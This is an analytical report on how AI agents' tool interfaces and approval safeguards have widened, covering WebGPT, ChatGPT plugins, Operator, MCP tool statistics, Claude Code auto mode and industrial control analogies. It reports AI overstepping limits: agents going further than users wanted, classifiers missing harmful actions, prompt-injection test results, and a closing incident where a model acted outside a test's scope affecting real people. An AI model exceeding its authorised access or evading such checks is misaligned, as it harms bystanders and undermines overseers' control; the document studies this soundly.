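In 2021 a team at OpenAI trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten commands the model could issue: search, follow a link, find text on a page, quote a passage, scroll up, scroll down, return to the top, go back, and two commands for stopping. The software ignored anything else the model wrote, but counted the attempt towards a maximum number of actions.

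WebGPT had no command for filling in a form. Nakano and colleagues explained that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this trick if the model stumbled on it. They considered the actual risk very low, because WebGPT could affect the outside world only by sending queries to a search engine and following existing links. But as capabilities increased, they wrote, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving a model access to the web.

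In March 2023 OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, noting that users had been asking for them since the product's launch. The browsing plugin could send only GET requests, which retrieve pages, so it still excluded "transactional" operations such as submitting a form. OpenAI wrote that these had "more surface area for security and safety issues". It acknowledged that the limit reduced the risks without eliminating them. Lockhart had pointed out two decades earlier that GET requests can change data on real web servers. A second plugin, the code interpreter, ran Python programs that the model wrote, but without internet access. OpenAI called this "the right initial tradeoff", although it made the tool less useful.

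These limits applied only to two plugins. Instacart, OpenTable, Zapier and nine other companies also built plugins, which could let ChatGPT take actions such as ordering food. Each plugin offered a documented set of calls to one company's service. OpenAI described such plugins as a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the outside world, so at that point it preferred many narrow commands to one broad one.

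OpenAI took the opposite approach in January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own web browser. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the agent could use "all the actions a mouse and keyboard allow", including submitting forms. The risk that had justified the earlier limit remained, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to redirect an agent, an attack called prompt injection. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model behind Operator recognized all but one of the prompt injection attempts in an early internal test.

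OpenAI gave Operator other safeguards in place of the 2023 browser's restricted interface. It trained the model to ask the user before placing an order or sending an email, and "for now" to decline banking transactions. It also blocked some websites and added a second model that could pause the agent if something looked suspicious. A web page cannot persuade a model to use a command that does not exist, but a trained refusal works only when the model follows its training. Operator therefore had a wider interface than the 2023 browser, even if it behaved well most of the time.

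OpenAI gave a practical and a commercial reason for the change. An agent that can use an ordinary website does not need a custom connection to it. Operator would also help companies that "desire higher rates of conversion", meaning more visitors who buy something. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber were among its partners. The two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent that books a table for its user has to submit the booking form regardless of who profits. OpenAI also named "expanding the action space of agents" as the next problem it planned to explore. Widening was therefore a goal in itself, whereas in the industrial cases it was usually a by-product of some other improvement.

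In July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT as an "agent mode" that users could select from a menu. ChatGPT, whose earlier browser could only retrieve pages, could now fill in forms. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT gained full support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) calls this a long-requested feature and notes that ChatGPT's built-in tools had until then mainly read or fetched data. Users who switch on developer mode can also connect tools that write data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes the mode as "powerful but dangerous" and warns that a mistaken write could destroy data.

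These steps considerably expanded ChatGPT's reach, but most of them do not clearly count as scope creep under the definition used here. OpenAI announced them, and for Operator it also published the new risks and ran new safety tests.

### Anthropic: computer use and MCP

Three months before Operator, Anthropic had released a similar ability called "computer use", which lets its model Claude look at screenshots and then move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) contrasts this with "making specific tools to help Claude complete individual tasks". *Developing a computer use model* explains that developers, who had previously built tools to suit the model, could now "make the model fit the tools", meaning the software people already use.

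Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. It lifted that restriction for the public release but warned developers that a screenshot could contain a prompt injection. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce the ability while its models were still relatively weak, so it could deal with problems "before the stakes are too high".

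Nakano and colleagues had also assumed that the danger grows with the model's capabilities, but they wanted permission to become harder to get, whereas Anthropic wanted to give it early and learn from the results. Anthropic's approach does let people find mistakes while they do little damage. Its model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people score 70 to 75%, so it was not yet capable of much deliberate harm. But OpenAI's model scored 38.1% on the same test three months later, and a more capable model can do far more through the same mouse and keyboard. The argument for early release therefore holds only if someone reconsiders the permission as models improve. That becomes harder once customers depend on computer use, and Asana, DoorDash and Replit were already experimenting with it when Anthropic announced it.

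MCP followed in November 2024 to reduce the work of connecting models to data. Anthropic wrote that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation." Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services might take 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, it takes 110 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service. This reduction is a strong technical reason for a standard, which also makes new commands much easier to add.

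The MCP announcement mostly discussed access to data, such as files and business records, but MCP has always let servers take actions as well as read data. One of the first ready-made servers was for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser, so general-purpose tools were available through MCP from the day it was released.

### Why a browser or a shell has no listed bounds

The tool list entry for a narrow tool such as `get_weather` gives a fair idea of the tool's effects. A general-purpose tool may have an equally short entry, but its effects depend on things the entry does not describe.

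A tool that clicks on the screen, for example, needs only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position. A screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels has 1,024,000 places to click. The software can check that a position is on the screen, but the same click might close an advertisement on one page and confirm a purchase on another. Modbus function code 06 has the same weakness. The actions available through a browser also change much more often than those available through a PLC. When a company adds a "delete account" button to its website, every agent that can log in gains a new action, even though nobody has edited a tool list.

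When an agent uses a shell or a code interpreter, the argument it passes is a program. That program can repeat a step ten thousand times, start other programs, or install new software. A complete list of the tool's possible effects would have to include everything that any such program could do. Any limits come from the tool's environment, such as the permissions of the agent's account and the network it can use. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter could run almost any calculation, but its reach was small because it had no internet connection. An administrator who connected it to the internet would greatly extend its reach without changing its name or arguments.

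General-purpose tools can also let an agent bypass the limits on its other tools. Stein points out that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive in three ways: through a dedicated tool, a browser if the user supplies a login, or a code tool if the user supplies an access token. Removing the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open. An owner who carefully reviews each narrow tool and then adds a browser with saved passwords has in effect approved everything those passwords allow.

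There is still a good case for browser tools. OpenAI wanted to serve the "long tail" of uncommon tasks for which nobody will build a dedicated connection. For example, a small theatre may have a booking page but no API. Without a browser tool, its customers would have to make the booking themselves, or give the agent a shell and let it work out how.

### The study of 177,000 MCP tools

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute is the most detailed count of what developers have built for agents and what they install. He found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. He then removed duplicates, entries that were not servers, and servers that no user had starred. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

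A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 classifications and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two public libraries from which developers install software. He could match 3,854 of the servers to download data. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads according to the paper (24% in Stein's summary on the institute's website) to 65% over 16 months. The increase was larger among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

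He also separated narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones, which work in open environments such as the web or a whole computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads while their share of published servers stayed near 21%, which suggests that user demand explains the shift better than supply does. The labels are less reliable here, however. Six experts agreed with the model on 72% of servers, so a few wrong labels on popular servers could account for part of the nine-point rise.

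AI is also making new commands cheaper to build, so a vendor can profit from adding one that few customers want. Stein found traces of AI help in 6% of the new servers published in January 2025 and 55% of those published in January 2026. The real share is probably higher, because his method relies on labels and settings files that coding agents leave behind, and misses code that developers copy from a chat window. The figures don't show that agents are extending their own interfaces, because a person using a coding agent to write a server would leave the same traces.

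Some of the new tools are for consequential actions. Stein found that the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a later study by the AI company Cohere, describes a much larger set of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected from seven directories in May 2026. Stein used fewer directories and dropped unpopular servers, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth. Cohere says it measured the supply of tools, not their use. Only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a recognized work task from start to finish, though that is a stricter test than whether a tool can change something.

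Cohere also compared what developers had built with an earlier survey covering 65 occupations. The tools matched experts' opinions of what AI could do but were unrelated to what workers wanted automated. This is evidence that developers do not simply respond to workers' needs. It does not rule out commercial demand, since the buyers are usually employers, who may want different things than their staff do.

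### What agents do with their tools

The pattern in actual calls differs from the pattern in downloads. Composio, which connects agents to other companies' apps, publishes figures from a sample of its traffic in *Agents @ Work* (2026). In the week before November 18, 2026, 93% of the sampled calls were reads, 2.6% were creations, 2.6% were updates and 2.0% were deletions.

The workplace software company Atlassian reports that nearly a third of the calls to its own MCP server are writes. With more than five million calls each working day, that is roughly 1.6 million writes. Atlassian sells services that agents use, and it presents the figure as a success.

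The type of work explains some of the difference. Composio found 1.8 reads for every write in customer support, but 44 in email and 108 in calendars, and communication apps make up over 40% of its traffic. But the type of work doesn't explain all of the difference. Atlassian's best-known product, Jira, tracks tasks and software issues, and those categories have 22 and 6 reads per write in Composio's data, compared with only about two at Atlassian. The companies may have different customers or define a write differently.

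Agents can also act often even when most of their calls are reads. An agent that reads 13 emails before sending each reply acts in every task, yet 13 of every 14 calls, or 93%, are reads. The number of writes and what they change matter more for safety than their share of calls. In Composio's data, deletions are 2% of all calls but more than a quarter of writes.

Neither company's figures include most of what agents do through general-purpose tools. Composio counts requests to apps, so it would not count an agent deleting a file through a shell on its user's laptop. Stein's download figures include shell and browser tools, but not what agents do with them.

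### Telling a wider interface from a new product

Published tools, downloads and calls answer different questions, and none of them directly measures whether an existing interface has widened.

| Measure | Results | What an increase means |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 177,436 (Stein), 696,291 (Cohere) | Developers are offering more |
| Downloads | 65% action tools (Stein) | People are installing more servers, or different ones |
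| Calls | 7% writes (Composio), nearly a third (Atlassian) | Agents are using certain commands more often |

Downloads are the easiest to misread, because Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose one server has ten tools for reading a calendar and another has ten for operating a browser. In January, developers install the calendar server 80 times and the browser server 20 times. Action tools then account for 200 of 1,000 uses, or 20%. A year later, they install the calendar server 300 times and the browser server 700 times, and action tools' share rises to 70%.

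Neither server has changed, and the download figures don't show whether any existing agent's interface has widened. The figures are the same whether newcomers installed the browser server for newly built agents, which widens no existing interface, or people added it to hundreds of agents that could previously only read a calendar.

The calls an agent makes don't necessarily show when its permissions widened. An agent may have had permission to delete records for a year before it first does so. A rise in deletions would then show only that it had started using that permission.

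Showing that an interface has widened requires following it over time, as the successive Modbus specifications make possible. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so his data cannot show whether a server that began with read-only tools later added others. The histories of Siri and ChatGPT do follow individual products over time, and ChatGPT's is the clearer case of a company lifting a limit it had introduced for safety. But both products are well known and may not be typical of the thousands of smaller servers.

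Atlassian also widened an existing interface because customers were already using it heavily. After seeing how often agents were writing to its products, it added functions that let an agent create a work item, attach a file, edit an earlier comment and link the item to the incident behind it, all in one sequence. Atlassian wrote that usage data had shown it "exactly where to invest." The additions look like ordinary growth, since the server was always meant to let agents work in Atlassian's products.

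A researcher could look for the same pattern elsewhere by saving the tool lists, permissions and approval settings of a fixed group of servers every month. Comparing them would reveal new commands and looser permissions or approval requirements. It would miss much of the change in general-purpose tools, because a browser's entry in the list can stay the same for years while the websites it opens keep adding functions.

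## Approval prompts and mode switches that stop restraining

An interface can widen without any new commands if a gate stops restricting the existing ones. For example, someone can leave the gate open, as the technician at the invented pumping station did with the key switch.

People bypass a gate when they send a command by a route the gate does not cover, such as a second PLC cable that has no key switch. They pass a gate by habit when they still go through the check but no longer look at what they are approving. If the technician turned the key every time the contractor phoned, without asking what the adjustment was, the switch would still work but would not block any of the contractor's adjustments.

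| Failure | What an inspector finds | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | The gate is closed, but commands take effect anyway | Extend the check to the other route |
| Left open | The gate is open | Close it, and sound an alarm when it opens |
| Passed by habit | The gate is closed and every approval is on record | Ask less often, or use a different check |

Habitual approval is the hardest of these to detect, because a careful person would also approve everything if every request were harmless. To tell the two apart, someone has to include a test request that a careful person would refuse.

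### Modicon's memory protection

Modicon's 484 controller had a key switch for memory protection. With the switch on, nobody could change the control program from a programming panel or a computer. But Modicon warned in its 1996 guide that four Modbus commands override memory protection: codes 05 and 15, which write outputs, and codes 06 and 16, which write registers. The output commands also override the "disabled" state, which maintenance staff use to disconnect an output from the control program. On some controllers, a computer could also use code 17 to check whether memory protection was on.

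The override is less drastic than it sounds. The key on the 484 was meant to protect the program and never covered registers and outputs, which change constantly in normal operation. A value written to a register or output also lasts only until the program next calculates that register or output, typically within 4 to 20 milliseconds on the 484. Values that the program never calculates stay as written, so the override had its most lasting effect on settings, such as a pressure limit that operators enter by hand.

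The guide gives no reason for the override. A Modicon systems manual (1991) describes one use for such writes. Staff could plug a hand-held panel into a Modbus port on the shop floor to force outputs and change registers while troubleshooting. If the switch had blocked these writes too, operators would have needed the key for every change of setting, and some would probably have left the switch off. The bypass may therefore have helped to keep the program locked. But once an owner connected a locked controller to a Modbus network, every computer on that network could change its settings with the switch still on.

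Owners of some later controllers could close this route. *Configuration Extensions* (2002), from the manual for the ProWORX 32 programming software, describes an optional setting that confines Modbus writes to one block of outputs and one block of registers. In its example, outputs 17 to 1040 stay writable and all other outputs become protected. Everything is unprotected by default, so an owner had to know that writes were unrestricted in order to restrict them.

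### The Triton key switch

In 2017 attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers at a critical infrastructure facility in the Middle East. These controllers are separate from the ordinary control system and shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* explains that an attacker who reprograms both systems can make the plant unsafe without triggering the shutdown.

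The malware, known as Triton or HatMan, needed access to the safety network. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory from ICS-CERT, says it also needed the controller's key switch to be in the "program" position. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says the plant had allegedly left the switch there, although the "run" position would have prevented reprogramming. The manufacturer already told owners in its standard instructions never to leave the switch in "program".

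None of these accounts records why the switch was left open. Convenience is a plausible explanation, but nobody has established it for this plant, and simple forgetfulness would look the same. On another maker's controllers, described in Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*, the "run" position prohibits online editing, program downloads and firmware updates, so an engineer who wants to do any of these from an office needs someone to go to the cabinet and turn the key. Rockwell Automation recommends leaving the switch at "run" during operation and taking the key out. Eric Cosman, who spent most of his career at Dow Chemical, told Control Engineering that the attack was not unprecedented, and warned against underestimating "the hazards posed by human denial".

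The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operators' screens display an alarm whenever the key is in the program position. But turning the key is not a complete defence. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes since-fixed flaws that attackers could exploit in the same make of safety system even with the switch engaged.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

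Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a user's computer. Its original default was to ask the user before every edit and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative" and notes that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

All three failures occurred. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in "bypassPermissions", a mode with no prompts. In this report's terms, that mode is a gate left open.

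Users bypassed the prompts with allow-rules, which exempt particular commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A user with a Python rule still sees a prompt when the agent asks to delete a folder with a shell command, but not when the agent writes a Python program to delete it.

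Users approved 97% of the remaining prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering article, gives 93%, so either the rate has risen or the two figures were counted differently. Neither figure proves that users were approving out of habit without reading, since Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans of work the agent presents. Users can therefore be critical, but a plan offers many more grounds for disagreement than a request to run a test.

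### From approving to interrupting

People may also supervise an agent without approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than checking each action.

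The two trends fit that account, but Anthropic mentions other explanations. The product started everyone on manual approval, so some people may have been adjusting it to their taste. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison could also reflect who kept using the product. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

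Interruptions also serve a different purpose from a gate. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have done so. And users can interrupt only after the agent has begun to act. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read a command and react. The longest ran for over 45 minutes, and the user might well be elsewhere for part of that time.

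This matters most for irreversible actions, where stepping in afterwards is too late. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic first offered automatic approval, or auto mode, as an optional preview, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 7, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first.

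In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. The classifier compares most other actions with what the user asked for, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

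Some parts of auto mode are stricter than the prompts were. It suspends the broad allow-rules, which closes the Python route. It also blocks sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

In the three tests reported in the engineering article, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true rate in the last test could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly authorize overwriting its history.

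Anthropic chose these rates over those of a stricter version, which missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. That would mean 850 needless blocks in 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 40. By accepting more misses to get fewer blocks, Anthropic traded some safety for convenience, as a technician does by leaving a key in the program position, though on a much smaller scale. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

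### The test with 1,053 testers

Few people may review that carefully. For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

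The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
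| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

The classifier and the old prompts together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because people caught just 5% of what the classifier missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain that decline, but even the fresher testers missed about five in six. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in someone else's test environment, whereas a developer working on her own company's database has more to lose. The test is strong evidence that prompts can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often they fail in real work.

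The commands were also "clearly dangerous", the kind a classifier should be good at catching. The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from cases that depended on what the user meant, where an attentive user has the advantage of knowing her own intent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flagged harmless sessions in each mode, because they are shares of flagged sessions only.

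Blocks are another doubtful measure of success. The payroll software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier was useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 ordinary actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

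### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar choice of settings. "Full Access" runs without approval, while "Auto-review" adds an automatic check. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with prompt injections, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. With the checks off, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against an OpenAI model and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. With the checks on, the rates were 5.83% and zero.

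Anthropic's product did better, but its gate contributed almost nothing because its models had already resisted nearly every attack. OpenAI's gate stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test provides little evidence of which company has the better gate, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

Cursor, another programming tool, also has a feature called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make the same case for it that Anthropic makes for auto mode. They write that asking before every action is the easy answer, but that after enough repeated prompts "people stop reading carefully". Three competitors have adopted automatic review, which suggests they had a common problem. That problem may have been unsafe approvals or annoyed customers, since repeated prompts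 cause both.

### A gate removed or a gate replaced?

On one view, Anthropic removed an approval step because customers found it inconvenient. Commands that used to wait for a person's approval now take effect without it, and the company gains if customers leave its agents running for longer. It advertises that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published the same day, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In it, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time".

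The other view is that approval prompts had already failed and Anthropic replaced them with a better safeguard. A quarter of sessions had no prompts, many users had rules that let the agent skip them, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. For a user who clicked through prompts, auto mode reduces what the agent can do unchecked.

The two views lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was mainly responding to inconvenience, it will probably keep cutting interruptions even where that reduces safety, and extend auto mode to settings where it has little evidence. If it was mainly repairing a failed gate, the miss rate will probably fall, the share of sessions with no gate will probably drop from 25%, and Anthropic will probably tighten the check after incidents even when users complain.

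So far there is some evidence for both. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans, although it had published data only for Claude Code. It said it had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But it also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the classifier, and after Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included a set that Anthropic never saw, so it could not have tuned the classifier to that set. Anthropic has not published the most useful figure, the share of ungated sessions since the change.

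An approval check that misses a smaller share of dangerous commands could still let more through if the agent attempts more of them. In the controlled test, people missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number got through. An agent that works nine times longer between interruptions does not necessarily attempt nine times as many dangerous commands, and a 25% increase in output is far below an eightfold one. Compared with a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands, however, auto mode would let more through even if the agent attempted no more than before.

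The evidence therefore suggests that auto mode replaces one restraint with another for typical users but removes a restraint for careful ones. Almost all of it comes from Anthropic, which was reporting on its own product, designed the main comparison and paid for the outside tests, though it also published figures that count against auto mode. In February, Anthropic advised regulators not to require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The test supports that claim for inattentive users, but Anthropic would also benefit if regulators followed the advice.

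Some users still approve actions by hand where a mistake would do the most harm. Vorwerck reports that Zhou goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks each command when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. These users see far fewer prompts than under the old default and may read them more carefully as a result, but neither Anthropic nor its customers have tested whether they do.

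## Whether agents will follow the industrial pattern, premise by premise

The histories of industrial protocols and bank security modules suggest an argument about AI agents, with four premises:

1. A wider interface lets an agent do more valuable work.
2. Whoever sets the interface's width gains more from widening it than they lose.
3. Commands are easier to add than to remove.
4. Nobody outside can refuse.

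The argument is that if all of these premises are true, agent interfaces will widen beyond what is safe. The industrial record only partly supports the comparison. The public list of Modbus codes became shorter after 1996, although private codes and message contents still allowed a great deal.

### A wider interface lets an agent do more valuable work

The independent researcher Gwern gave an influential defence of this premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested in 2011 that developers could build AI systems that advise people and leave the acting to them. Karnofsky called such a system a "tool", but "advisory AI" is clearer because the commands available to an agent are also called tools. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. An agent would do the same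 calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software and leave out the action.

Gwern's economic objection is that people are slow. Suppose an agent takes nine minutes to prepare a customer's refund and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval lets the company handle 11% more refunds. If a better model prepares the refund in one minute, dropping the approval doubles the output. A human check therefore reduces output by a larger proportion as the AI gets faster. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

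This is an argument for relaxing gates, which is only one way to widen an interface. Gwern's own example is a high-frequency trading program, which may place thousands of orders without human approval yet have almost no commands except placing and cancelling orders. A fault can still cause large losses before staff understand it, but the owner gets the benefit of speed without giving the program a browser or a shell.

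Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should perform at least as well as an advisory AI. By the same reasoning, an agent with 100 tools can ignore 90 of them and match an agent that has only the other ten. But Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent that sometimes picks the wrong tool could do worse with 100 than with ten, especially if several have similar descriptions. Developers can reduce this problem by showing the agent only the tools that seem relevant, but this may leave out the one it needs.

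The benefit of extra choice may also level off quickly. Gwern mentions a result from queueing theory that picking the better of two queues, instead of joining one at random, brings almost all the improvement that comparing more queues would. The analogy to tools is loose, but an agent that already has a browser and a shell probably gains less from its next tool than it did from those two.

Many of Gwern's other examples concern a neural network that chooses which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing or which training examples to learn from. A system can do all of this without a wider interface or access to a customer's database.

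The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that the two kinds of system specialize more than they compete. In his view, most of an AI's intelligence comes from a very large model trained to make predictions from fixed data, because trillions of training steps would be impractical if the model had to act and wait for a result at each one. He called this model an "intelligence forklift" and estimated that it accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind a system such as GPT-3.5. A small amount of further training and instructions then turns it into a chatbot or an agent. His estimate applies to models of that period, and developers have since put much more computation into training by trial and error.

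Barak's reply is compatible with the premise. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not claim that advisory AI could bring the same economic benefits. But if he is right about the forklift, a developer can take commands away from an agent without making the underlying model much less intelligent. Eric Drexler disagrees with the premise more directly in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists as further reading. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow advisory systems to win economically despite the advantages of agents.

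#### RAND's comparison of two economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, tried to put a figure on what agents are worth. He simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace any worker or researcher. The difference appears in the formulas for total output, *Y*:

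Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

*K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma let ω vary from 1 to 10. He set α, which measures how strongly output depends on capital, at 0.35. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, output would be multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%. In Agent World, agents also do research, which raises *A*, and falling computer prices let their numbers grow faster than any human population.

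Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about the uncertain quantities:

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World. A minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of that difference. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In 2% of runs, it grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

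Most of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, and he calls the resulting difference "unsurprising". He also assumed that agents are safe and can fully replace people, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. He presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast.

The simulations are even less informative about the width of an interface. Agent World would include both an agent that can do a bookkeeper's whole job through twenty narrow commands and one with unrestricted access to the company's computers. Sytsma's figures suggest that replacing human labour could be extremely valuable, but they don't show how much of that value depends on giving agents a wider interface.

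The premise is broadly true, since an agent that can book a table is more useful than one that can only recommend a restaurant. The value of each additional command probably varies a lot between jobs.

### Whoever sets the width gains more than they lose

Developers evidently expect to gain from making AI systems agentic. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book campaign website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to do so because it makes business sense and their users want it. The page is advocacy, but OpenAI gave a similar reason when it launched Operator, which it presented as a way for companies to win more sales.

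The losses depend partly on who decides how wide the interface is. In the industrial cases, a vendor usually chose the commands and the plant's operator bore most of the risk. With agents, the customer often makes the final decision by installing a server or exempting a command from approval. A shopkeeper who lets an agent issue refunds risks her own money, so she has good reason to set a limit. But if she lets it post reviews of rival shops, most of the harm falls on other people. The premise is therefore most plausible where an agent can affect strangers.

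Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations, none of whom had decided how much access the model should have.

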